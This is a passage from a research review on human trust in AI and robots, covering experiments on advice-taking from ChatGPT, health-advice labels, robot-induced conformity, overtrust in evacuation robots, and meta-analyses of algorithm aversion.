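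Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, named the same source to every participant and examined differences in what people believed about it. They told 410 American adults that ChatGPT would advise them on 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers. Before or after this task, people rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and guilt.

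On average, people gave ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. They adopted its answer in 58% of disagreements. People who rated its intelligence 10 points higher followed it roughly 3 percentage points more often, while those who rated its experience higher followed it somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an AI with emotions as more volatile or biased, and so as a worse guide to facts.

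People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were no more likely to follow its advice, and if anything slightly less likely (a correlation of −0.10). But they were more likely to say they trusted its advice in general (0.25). If researchers had measured only ratings, they would have concluded that seeing a machine as conscious makes people rely on it.

These results don't separate expertise from agency. The intelligence ratings included "knowing" and "memory", which would help a source get facts right, but also "choosing", "deciding" and "planning", which are closer to perceived agency. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's description of a robot with a mind also combined the two. The results are correlations, so people who already found ChatGPT useful may have followed it more and rated it as more intelligent for that reason. The task probably didn't change the ratings, since people who rated ChatGPT's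 intelligence after the task gave it about the same ratings as those who did so before.

The answers attributed to ChatGPT were right 62% of the time, within half a percentage point of the participants' own first answers, so following the advice barely affected their accuracy. Participants who happened to receive better advice were no more likely to take it. They had no feedback, and as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people did not adjust to an advisor whose answers they couldn't check.

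### Health advice from professionals and machines

Machines often lose their advantage when the alternative is a doctor or nurse. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people short answers to health questions, such as what to do for burns. Half read answers by health professionals, and half read answers by OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers labelled three of each person's six answers as coming from human professionals and three as coming from AI, regardless of who had written them. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

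| Actual writer | Labelled as human professionals | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

The human label raised trust by about 0.2 points, whether GPT-4 or a professional had written the answer. Apart from the label, GPT-4's answers earned slightly more trust than the professionals' answers, by less than 0.1 points. Comparing the answers without changing their labels would not have revealed the label's effect.

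Both effects were small. The researchers had screened GPT-4's answers for relevance and harmful content, so the results don't apply to everything a chatbot might say. Each participant saw both labels and could have guessed that the labels mattered. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings. In that study, Sun and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart rate and skin responses, which predicted with 73% accuracy whether a person's stated trust was high or low.

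The preference for the human label seems to contradict Colombatto and Fleming's results, but the human in their study was an anonymous participant who was right about two-thirds of the time, not a professional. Changing the label from "AI" to "human professionals" adds medical expertise as well as a mind, so the label's advantage could come from either.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, came closer to separating them. They randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to read advice from a licensed nurse on a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. In three stories, the source advised a person with high cholesterol about eating eggs, a person with chest discomfort about going to hospital, and a woman about freezing her eggs to have children later.

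People found advice from the human nurse more credible than advice from either AI, even the one with medical training. This may be because a licensed nurse has passed exams and can lose the licence for giving dangerous advice, rather than because a nurse has a mind. Neither AI came with an equivalent to the licence. An experiment could test this explanation by describing an AI whose advice a hospital has approved and takes responsibility for.

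The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as the source did, and sometimes more. People found advice more credible when it matched common sense, such as cutting down on saturated fat, than when it was accurate but surprising, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. The difference was greater for the chest discomfort, where a mistake could be fatal. On the Bayesian model, people should doubt an unlikely claim more, but here that doubt led them to reject good advice.

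People also drew different conclusions about expertise from the same label. Those who were more sceptical of medicine thought the human nurse less competent and the AI nurse more competent. Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't identify the source in an attention check. The remaining participants had therefore noticed the label, but they may also have inferred from the check that it was important.

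The advantage of human experts doesn't extend to every subject. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study of sports assessments around the 2024 Olympic Games, people felt slightly surer of their own judgements after seeing information labelled as coming from AI than from an expert. Sport produces plenty of statistics, and people may expect a machine to handle them well.

### A robot, a smart speaker and a person

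Finkel and Krämer (2022), in *Humanoid Robots*, measured three parts of credibility, namely expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill, using McCroskey and Teven's scale. Each of 338 participants watched a one-minute video about a German reform of financial support for students. The presenter was one of three people, one of two humanoid robots (Nao or Pepper), or one of two smart speakers. Half the participants heard correct information, and half heard the false claim that the government was about to reverse the reform.

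People rated the human speakers clearly higher than both the robots and the smart speakers for trustworthiness and goodwill. For competence, the humans scored only about a third of a point higher than the robots on a seven-point scale, and did not differ significantly from the smart speakers. The machines therefore lost credibility mainly because people doubted their honesty or their concern for the listener, and much less because people doubted their knowledge.

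Participants rated the robots about as low as the smart speakers, both for credibility and for understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, even though the robots had bodies. They saw all four machines as machinelike, but found a smart speaker with a screen slightly more humanlike than the other three.

But this experiment changed more than a label. The people spoke in their own voices, whereas the machines used synthetic ones, and a flat voice could make any speaker seem less caring. The questions may also have favoured the humans. It is hard to say whether a smart speaker "has my interests at heart", and someone who gives it a low score may only mean that it cannot care about anyone.

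False information did not make any of the speakers less credible. This is surprising because 47 people in an earlier test had rated the false text 44 points less believable than the true one on a scale of about 100. Someone who hears an unlikely claim should usually lose some trust in its source, as the person with the two boxes did. Finkel and Krämer suggest that participants had no reason to care whether the speaker was right, since nothing they did depended on it.

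### A robot that wants to sell something

A listener may trust a robot less because of who owns it. In *The robotic mentalist* (2022), Finkel and Krämer tested this with 200 people, mostly students, who each talked to a Pepper robot about a gift for someone they knew. The robot asked five questions, then recommended the same three vouchers to everyone: a dinner in the dark, a float in salt water, and a city trip.

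The researchers told half the participants that a company selling vouchers supported the robot, and the other half that a student project helping shoppers supported it. The company's robot promised to consider other sellers, then recommended only the company's own vouchers. The logo of the company or project stayed on the robot's screen throughout.

Participants also read one of three descriptions of the robot's mind. The robot was said to react mechanically, to have its own interests but be unable to tell what others believed, or to understand that other people could hold different beliefs. In one picture story, somebody moved a muffin while its owner wasn't looking, and participants had to say where the robot would expect the owner to search. They could not continue until their answer fitted the description they had read.

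Finkel and Krämer expected a robot described as understanding people to seem more credible, unless its owner wanted to sell something, because people might then think it was using that understanding to manipulate them. Neither the description nor the owner had a significant overall effect on the robot's perceived competence, trustworthiness or goodwill, or on whether people thought the vouchers were suitable and would buy them.

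Participants could then give up 10 points for the robot's hints in a quiz about vouchers. Each correct answer was worth 10 points, and every 10 points earned a euro for an animal shelter. Sixty-five people accepted the robot's help when told the student project was behind it, and 66 when told the company was.

The owner's effect on trustworthiness and goodwill depended slightly on how the robot was described, but not as predicted. Company ownership lowered trustworthiness from 5.0 to 4.4 when the robot was described as having its own interests but not understanding others, and made almost no difference with the other two descriptions. The researchers think this pattern was probably due to chance.

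People who read that the robot understood beliefs thought it was more empathic, but not more credible. This is better evidence about perceived mind than a comparison of "human" and "AI" labels, because the descriptions gave no information about the robot's knowledge of vouchers. But an earlier study by Mou and others found that people revised price estimates more often when a robot had shown that it understood false beliefs. Finkel and Krämer suggest that in their study, talking to the robot outweighed what people had read about it. Whichever description they had read, people had the same scripted conversation, in which the robot thanked them and asked the next question regardless of what they said.

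The result counts somewhat against Clark and Fischer's idea that people judge a robot by its principals, which predicts that changing the owner should change how far people follow the robot. But the test was weak, because participants rated the company's intentions as only half a point more manipulative than the student project's on a seven-point scale, and 54 of the 200 could not correctly say afterwards which kind of organisation they had dealt with. The experiment also took place at a university, where a sales pitch may have seemed unreal. When asked who had chosen the vouchers, 168 people named the robot, and hardly anyone named the organisation behind it.

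### Good and bad stories about the same face

Owners' motives may matter more when the harm is obvious. Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, paired photographs of real humanoid robots with short invented stories. In the stories, one robot taught social skills to people with autism, another put together orders in a warehouse, and a third reported children to the secret police. Different participants heard different stories about the same robot, so differences in the robots' faces could not explain the results.

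In the first experiment, 60 people rated robots with bad stories 3.4 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale than robots with neutral ones. Good stories raised the ratings by only 0.4. The stories also changed how people saw the robots' faces. People had rated all the expressions as about neutral beforehand, but afterwards they rated those of robots with bad stories about 1.1 points more negative than those of robots with neutral stories.

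These ratings concern whose interests the robot serves. A robot that informs on children could be extremely accurate, and someone who distrusts it might still believe its weather forecast. The experiment did not measure how competent the robots seemed or whether people would accept their factual statements.

In a second experiment with 30 people, bad stories also made the robots' behaviour seem more intentional, while good stories had no significant effect. Greater perceived agency was therefore associated with lower trust, as expected if people think a robot intends harm.

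To check whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, Maier and colleagues measured how far people in the second experiment had guessed its purpose and accounted for this in their analysis. Bad stories still made the expressions look more negative, and the effect tended to be strongest among those who knew least about the study's purpose. Brain activity differed between bad and neutral stories 130 to 180 milliseconds after people saw the face, which is probably too soon for a deliberate attempt to please the experimenter. But the bad robots did not produce a kind of early brain response that earlier studies had found for human faces with similar stories.

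## Experiments in which a robot in the room contradicts or pressures people

People can disagree with a label or a video without anyone noticing. It may be harder to contradict a robot aloud when it is at the same table and an experimenter is writing down the answers. Suppose a person sees someone put a prize in the right-hand box, and three robots then say, one after another, that it is in the left-hand box. The person might open the left-hand box for at least three reasons.

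The person may think the robots know better, perhaps because somebody has since moved the prize. This is informational influence. The person may instead be sure the prize is on the right but not want to stand out, which is normative influence. Or a robot may have told them to open the left box, and they obeyed without forming any view about the prize, which is compliance with an instruction. Only informational influence involves treating the robots as informative.

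Researchers can't separate these reasons just by recording which box people opened, so they vary the conditions. Letting people answer privately removes most of the pressure to fit in but leaves the robots' information intact. Researchers can also make the answer obvious. People then hardly need the robots' information, so those who still go along are probably responding to pressure, though some may start to doubt what they see. Another method is to record people's answers before and after they hear the robots, and again once the robots have gone. Someone who was only fitting in should then return to their first answer.

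### Lines with an obvious answer

The psychologist Solomon Asch devised the best-known test of normative influence in the early 1950s. A student sat among several actors, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On 12 of 18 trials, the actors all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. Students went along with them on about a third of these trials, although people working alone were almost always right. Vollmer, Read and colleagues note in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018) that participants tended to resist the group when they wrote their answers privately, and conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart.

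The effect has lasted. Franzen and Mader replicated it in human groups and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid people for correct answers (described in PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments*, 2023).

In the first attempts, robots did not have this effect on adults. In *A peer pressure experiment*, Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues (2014) replaced the actors with four Nao robots, each with its own outfit and a recorded human voice. According to Vollmer and colleagues, human groups influenced participants but the robots did not, whether the lines were easy or hard to compare.

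Vollmer and colleagues found the same result with 60 adults, 20 of whom worked alone, 20 with three human actors and 20 with three Nao robots. The robots turned to the screen, answered, and sometimes looked at the participant, who always answered last. When the group was wrong, the human actors cut the odds of a correct answer to about a fifth of the odds for people working alone. The robots had no significant effect, and their estimated effect was a slight improvement in accuracy. With groups of 20, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but an effect as large as the human one is unlikely.

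Children behaved differently. The researchers tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a school in Plymouth, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. When the robots were wrong, the children with them were significantly less accurate than those tested alone, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Since there were two wrong lines, random mistakes would have matched only about half the time. When the robots were right, the children with them were no less accurate than those tested alone, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

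The adults' resistance is evidence against the idea that people automatically apply human social rules to machines. It is less clear that the children gave in to social pressure. Vollmer and colleagues infer this because the task was easy, but they never asked the children to answer privately or again without the robots. Some children may have believed the robots had better eyesight, and others may have assumed that the experimenter, who had introduced the task as an "eye test", agreed with the robots. The study also didn't test children with human actors, so it can't show whether children treat robots differently from people.

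Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, argued that people are more likely to meet robots in a group made up mostly of humans than to be the only human among robots. They ran Asch's task in a mixed group of this kind and, unlike the earlier studies of adults, found that a social robot could induce normative conformity. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because other people were present. People might be willing to disagree with a robot but reluctant to let others see them do it.

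The robots' size and appearance may also matter. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that adults might not form social bonds with small humanoids, and a Nao is only 58 centimetres tall. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) outlined a version with industrial robots, which already work alongside people but are rarely used in this research.

### Questions without an obvious answer

If adults resist robots mainly because they can see that the robots are wrong, they should conform more when they can't be sure. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) tested this with a card game. Thirty people each played 20 rounds with three MyKeepons, snowman-shaped robots 15 centimetres tall. In each round, players heard a word such as "irony" and chose which of six whimsical drawings fitted it best. They could change their choice before learning which card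 was correct.

Before making their final choice, half the participants saw how many players had chosen each card, but not who had chosen it. In six rounds, all three robots first picked the same plausible card, which was always different from the participant's. Participants who saw the counts switched to the robots' card 29% of the time. Those who did not see them switched to that card 6% of the time, which shows how often people would have switched to it anyway.

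Much of this influence seems to have been informational. In one of the six rounds, every participant chose a picture of a hand holding a tornado for the word "control", and nobody switched. When the researchers asked participants why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who had seen the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers, and none mentioned pressure.

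On a separate question, however, people who had seen the robots' choices reported more pressure from the robots than the others did (2.7 compared with 1.6 on a five-point scale), and those who reported more pressure switched more often. Participants may have been reluctant to admit in their own words that they gave in to toy-sized robots, or they may have noticed that they kept switching and concluded that they had felt pressured. Everyone's final choice also appeared on the screen with their name, so participants had some reason to avoid standing out.

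The robots' mistakes affected people's choices. The table shows how often participants switched to the robots' card, grouped by what had happened the last time all three robots disagreed with them.

| What happened last time | Switched this time |
|---|---|
| Switched, and was right | 55% |
| Switched, and was wrong | 29% |
| Kept own card, and was right | 25% |
| Kept own card, and was wrong | 26% |

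Of the people who switched and were wrong, 56% never switched to the robots' card again. This was reasonable, because the robots were right in only three of these six rounds and the participants' own first choices were right in the other three. But the upper two rows are based on few cases, because fifteen people switched about 26 times in total and a switch in the last round could not affect a later one.

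The same laboratory then tried to separate the two kinds of influence in a similar game with 63 people. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues found that people conformed more when they had more information about the robots' answers, which the researchers interpret as informational influence. People also conformed more, and reported more pressure, when they knew they were in a minority, which the researchers interpret as normative influence. The second inference is weaker because learning that three players disagree with you is also evidence that you may be wrong. Even someone who doesn't care about the robots' opinion of them might switch for that reason.

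Larger groups of robots may have more influence. Shiomi and Hagita (2019), in *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, had 54 adults compare lines that differed by 1 to 3 millimetres after hearing wrong answers from two, four or six small tabletop robots. People followed six robots significantly more than two or four, but did not rate themselves as more influenced by six robots or less confident in their own answers. Women conformed more than men.

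If the six robots run the same software, their agreement is little better evidence than one robot repeating itself. The experiment also had no control group of people who worked alone, and some answers that matched the robots' were probably ordinary mistakes, since the lines were very similar.

Robots can influence people even when the robots are out of sight. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) analysed data from 75 people who estimated lengths on a touchscreen, saw a partner's estimate, and could then move their own estimate towards it. A third of them thought the partner was another participant, a third the humanoid robot iCub, and a third a computer. The same algorithm produced all the partners' estimates, and nobody received feedback on accuracy.

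People moved further towards the robot's estimates than towards those of the person or the computer. The gap was widest at the start and shrank as people saw more of the estimates, so it probably came from their expectations of robots. Zonca and colleagues conclude that how far people followed the robot depended on how competent they thought it was, whereas social considerations also affected how far they followed a person. However, the difference could be partly due to only the robot group having met its partner beforehand, or to the data for the human and robot groups having come from two separate earlier studies.

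### Following a guide robot that had got lost

Errors that reduce conformity in a card game may matter less in an emergency. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided people to a meeting room. The experimenters then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot had guided half of the 26 participants badly a few minutes earlier, but all 26 followed it in the emergency.

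The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the robot in this research led people in circles or into the wrong room, and sometimes stopped altogether, after which a researcher said it had broken down. When participants opened the door and saw smoke, the robot's "Emergency Guide Robot" sign was lit and it was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Participants had come in through a nearby doorway with exit signs.

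In further tests, the robot also made obvious errors during the emergency itself. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), people then began to question its directions, but some still followed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The main result is about what people chose to do, and because everyone followed the robot, it can't show whether the earlier failure made them less willing to follow it. It also doesn't show that a robot was necessary, since the experiment didn't include a lit arrow pointing to the back exit, which might have had the same effect. And a person who sees smoke may reasonably think that a machine labelled as an emergency guide has information about the fire, even if it is bad at finding meeting rooms.

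### Odd requests from a faulty robot

In the emergency experiment, the robot appeared to be helping. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, tested whether people would also do things that seemed wrong. Forty people came one at a time to a University of Hertfordshire research house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, but a robot was there. It worked properly for some participants, but for others it did something other than what they had selected and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

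The robot then asked each participant to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. It also gave them the password for the friend's account. People with the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy than people with the working robot did, but they were about as willing to do what it asked.

Obeying the faulty robot does not show that people believed it, since a person can pour juice into a plant without accepting any claim about what plants need. In a later paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem and colleagues sorted the participants' explanations. Twenty-six of the 40 said, in effect, that they were just following instructions, six expressed regret, and eight referred to the experiment or said they would not normally behave that way. One participant had thought the request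 unusual but, "knowing it was an experiment", considered it best to obey.

### Trust in the experimenter

This suggests a general objection to such experiments, that participants may have trusted the university rather than the robot. People in a university building can assume that nobody will let them come to serious harm, and that the letters are props. Some of Salem and colleagues' participants thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer. If so, a navigation error would give them little reason to disobey, since they thought the orders came from a person who had not made the error.

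An earlier result fits this objection. The World Economic Forum reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had previously made mistakes. Those participants were not in a building that somebody was responsible for, but they also faced no smoke, so urgency could explain the difference equally well. Robinette and colleagues suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under time pressure, as AFCEA, a defence and technology association, reported.

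In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues used a simulated building in which a robot directed people a different way from a crowd of animated figures. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave explanations. This is some evidence that they used the content of its messages and did not just obey any instruction the experiment gave them.

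Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) ran a live experiment with 112 people, reported in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*. They set off a smoke alarm without warning while participants were busy with what they thought was the whole study. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed. Because the alarm was unexpected, participants were less likely to be acting out a part. But they could still have followed because they trusted the building or its owners, who had presumably approved the robot.

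A stronger test would compare the robot with a plain sign pointing the same way, or tell some participants that the robot belonged to an outside company and that the university had not checked it. As Salem and colleagues point out, ethics limits what researchers can test. Trust matters most when people have something to lose, but an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment that puts participants at real risk.

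### A robot that disputes a memory

A robot at home could contradict what people remember. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people an online video, filmed from the user's viewpoint, of a healthcare robot called Furhat. The robot said it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication. The user remembered the time as 5 p.m. Participants imagined themselves as the user and said what they would do.

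In total, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was and how much it explained. The more transparent version gave details from its records, including a mention of an iPad on the family's shared account. Neither difference significantly affected when people would take the medication.

The explanation changed why people thought the times differed, but had no measurable effect on their choices. With the less transparent robot, 50% blamed the user, for instance for misremembering, and about 5% thought somebody else had changed the information. With the more transparent one, 22% blamed the user and 35% thought somebody else had changed the information. The explanation mentioned a shared account, which pointed directly to other members of the family, so the result may be due more to that clue than to transparency in general.

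Wang and colleagues describe the preference for the robot as a tendency towards overtrust. This label is hard to justify for many participants, because nobody knew which time was correct, and an electronic schedule is often better evidence than memory. It is more convincing for those who suspected a malfunction or interference and followed the robot anyway. The memory in question also belonged to a fictional user, and participants might have been less willing to follow the robot if it had contradicted their own.

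### A robot that sounds sure

In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), forty Swedish high-school students each discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits in person with a robot. For each statement, they gave a preliminary answer, heard the robot's arguments, and then gave a final answer. The robot argued for the correct answer six times and the wrong answer twice.

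The researchers used an earlier test to estimate how well each student would do alone. Compared with these estimates, the robot influenced 75% of the students, improving their performance when it was right and harming it when it was wrong. Students with more experience of large language models were more likely to be influenced, especially on the two easiest questions, where the robot was wrong. Their experience had evidently not taught them to check AI's answers, although the heaviest users of such models may also be the people who already trust them most.

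On four questions of medium difficulty, the robot expressed different degrees of certainty. When certain, it spoke faster, looked directly at the student and used words such as "evidently". When uncertain, it paused, tilted its head and half closed its eyes. Students' answers matched the robot's 94% of the time when it seemed certain, 83% when neutral and 71% when uncertain. They also rated the certain robot as the most convincing.

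These percentages include students who already agreed with the robot, so they overstate how often it changed students' minds. The robot was right on all four questions, so its show of uncertainty only made students less likely to accept correct answers. González-Oliveras and colleagues recommend that educational robots match how certain they appear to how reliable their information is.

### Sad faces and apologies

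In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot fetched bricks and blocks for a small wall in one task, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage and reported the number, which participants needed for their next step. After a success, the robot showed a glad face and confirmed the result aloud. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance.

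Trust ratings rose after the robot succeeded and fell sharply after it failed. After the apology, people regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in their views of the robot's interaction and communication, while their view of its competence recovered only partly. A careful person should respond roughly this way, since an apology doesn't make the robot's next count more accurate.

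The researchers also asked participants whether they would give the robot the task again, but the recovery figures are based on ratings, not those choices. They compare the same people before and after the apology, so part of the improvement might have happened without it, as the disappointment wore off. Flanagan and colleagues' guessing game, in which children sometimes followed an apologetic robot more, did record whose answer the player chose. In a similar test for adults, the robot would miscount the bricks and apologise to only some participants, and the researchers would record who checks its next count.

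## Pooled results, surveys and observation outside the laboratory

Chance may strongly affect a result from 30 people on a mock construction task, or from 17 children with two furry robots. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining many studies. Because studies use different scales, researchers usually divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The result is called d or g, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

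Each average has a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The statistic I² estimates how much of the variation in results across studies comes from real differences rather than chance. If I² is high, the average may be a poor guide to any particular robot or task.

### People and machines that perform equally well

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 468 results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared people's responses to a human partner and to a machine partner that did the task equally well. The machines included robots, chatbots and virtual characters. A negative figure in the table means people responded less favourably to the machine.

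| Response to the partner | Studies | Average difference (g) | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on it or taking a risk on it | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 61% |
| Stated trust | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 77% |
| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 78% |
| Likeability | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 88% |
| Perceived agency | 11 | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 95% |

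Participants thought the machines were less competent than people and had much less agency, but relied on both about equally. This was reasonable, since the human and machine partners performed equally well. In a Bayesian analysis, the data on reliance were about 13 times more likely if there was no difference in reliance than if there was one. For stated trust, the ratio was only about 3, so a small preference for people remains possible.

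These rows come from different sets of studies, so the people who rated a machine as less competent were not necessarily the ones who relied on it. The first row also leaves out advice-taking, which Zhou and colleagues put in a category called "social alignment", along with moving in time with a partner and choosing how close to stand. That category's average was almost exactly zero (−0.004, interval −0.10 to 0.09), but this is weak evidence about advice in particular.

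The gap in perceived competence was larger for physical machines (−0.67) than for virtual ones (−0.23). It was also larger when the machine looked different from the human partner (−0.61) than when the two looked alike (−0.17, not significant). The researchers tested these factors one at a time, and robots usually look different from people, so the larger gap for physical machines may be due to their appearance rather than to having a body.

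Zhou and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. They included only partners that performed equally well, so their pooled results can't show how much a track record matters.

### When people prefer the machine

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is the largest recent pooled analysis of algorithm aversion, with 442 results from 163 studies and 82,078 participants. It includes the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues, which seem to conflict, and offers the explanation that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and they don't need an answer tailored to an individual.

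The results fit this explanation. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27, interval 0.17 to 0.37) and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50, interval −0.63 to −0.37). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting.

This is some indirect support for the importance of perceived expertise. Coders, rather than the participants, rated how capable AI would seem in each context, so the analysis can't show that the individuals who thought AI more capable were the ones who preferred it.

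The results also varied widely. After removing eight outliers, the researchers estimated the range in which 80% of similar new studies should fall. In the contexts that favoured AI, this range was −0.14 to 0.67, so some of these studies would still find that people preferred humans. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results. In contexts where AI seemed less capable and personal tailoring mattered, the results were lopsided, but large effects seemed to be missing, whereas journals tend to reject weak ones.

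Many of the pooled studies concern people's preferences rather than their beliefs. The list in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* includes work on job interviews, self-driving cars and luxury restaurants. A diner can prefer a human waiter without doubting what a machine says. No study on the list is later than 2022, so almost all of this evidence predates the wide use of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

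In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (d = −0.21, interval −0.29 to −0.14). They argue that resistance to AI depends heavily on context and often results from how researchers study it. Their data support this, since a new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from d = −1.20 to d = 0.78.

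The results vary partly because researchers compare AI with different kinds of people. People preferred a human expert to AI (−0.27) but had no preference between AI and a non-expert (0.01). This fits the label experiments, in which machines fared worse than nurses and doctors but not worse than anonymous participants. Aversion has also weakened. In studies from 2015 to 2019, people judged AI clearly less favourably than humans (−0.31), but in studies from 2020 onwards the difference was close to zero (0.02).

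The two pooled analyses have conflicting results for robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that when people prefer AI, the preference is stronger for robots than for algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found much more aversion to robots (−0.83) than to algorithms (−0.24), but only 13 of their 440 results concerned robots, so the robot estimate could easily change.

### What customers think and what they do

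In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026) pooled 943 results from 327 experiments, published up to June 2023, that compared robots, chatbots or algorithms with human staff. They expressed each result as a correlation, which is negative if people responded less favourably to the machine.

| Rating | Robots | Chatbots | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | −0.64 | −0.15 | −0.37 |
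| Warm | −0.38 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Competent | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The largest gaps between robots and people were in how humanlike and warm they seemed. Robots also seemed less competent, but the interval for that difference almost reaches zero (roughly −0.39 to 0), and the three kinds of machine did not differ significantly on competence.

For behaviour, such as choosing a machine or buying from it, the averages were between −0.04 and −0.01, and none was significant. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but end up treating them like human staff. This is plausible, but judging by the reported p-values, the interval around one of these averages runs from about −0.22 to 0.14, so behaviour could differ by as much as ratings of competence do.

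*AI aversion or appreciation?* also finds a gap between opinions and behaviour, but in the other direction. Where people prefer AI, they state a stronger preference than their behaviour shows. In both pools, then, behaviour is closer to neutral than opinion is, probably in part because behaviour also depends on things like price and convenience.

Looking human narrowed the gap between robots and human staff but widened it for chatbots. Algorithms did worse in jobs that call for high expertise, such as a doctor's, than in simpler ones, such as recommending clothing sizes. Gelbrich and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias.

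### Liking, confiding and relying under one name

The average in the customer studies was −0.13 across all machines and responses. This average combines ratings of how humanlike the machines seem (−0.38) with measures of behaviour (close to zero), so it doesn't accurately summarise either.

An average can mislead even more when the effects have opposite signs. Suppose telling jokes makes children like a robot more (d = 0.4) but accept its answers less often (d = −0.4). If one study measures liking, another measures reliance, and both results are labelled "trust", the pooled effect is zero. A reader would wrongly conclude that jokes make no difference. A high I² would show that the results vary between studies, but not that the studies measured different things.

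In *A Meta-analysis on Children’s Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem by dividing trust into two kinds. "Competency trust" covered accepting a robot's names for things, following its instructions and rating it as helpful. "Social trust" covered telling the robot personal things or expecting it to keep a secret. They treated liking and friendship separately. The 20 studies they analysed all involved a physical robot, so the meta-analysis leaves out the many selective-trust experiments that used videos.

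Even social trust may take more than one form. A child might tell a robot a secret because it seems like a loyal friend, or because it seems like an object that can't judge anyone. In a 2013 study, one language learner felt comfortable practising English with a robot because it was "just a toy". The two reasons imply opposite beliefs about the robot's mind, and neither implies that the child would believe what the robot says.

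The researchers tested whether people trust robots more when the robots are more human-like. They counted a human as more human-like than a robot, an expressive robot as more so than a plain one, and a robot that made mistakes as more so than one that did not. A positive figure means that being more human-like increased trust.

| Outcome | Average effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social trust | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
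| Competency trust, analysed alone | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |
| Competency trust, analysed together with social trust | −0.26 | −0.45 to −0.07 |
| Liking, analysed together with social trust | −0.54 | −1.00 to −0.09 |

There is tentative evidence that human-like features make children trust a robot's competence less, but this effect appears in only one of the two analyses. The other analysis gives an estimate with the opposite sign, so the result depends on the choice of statistical model.

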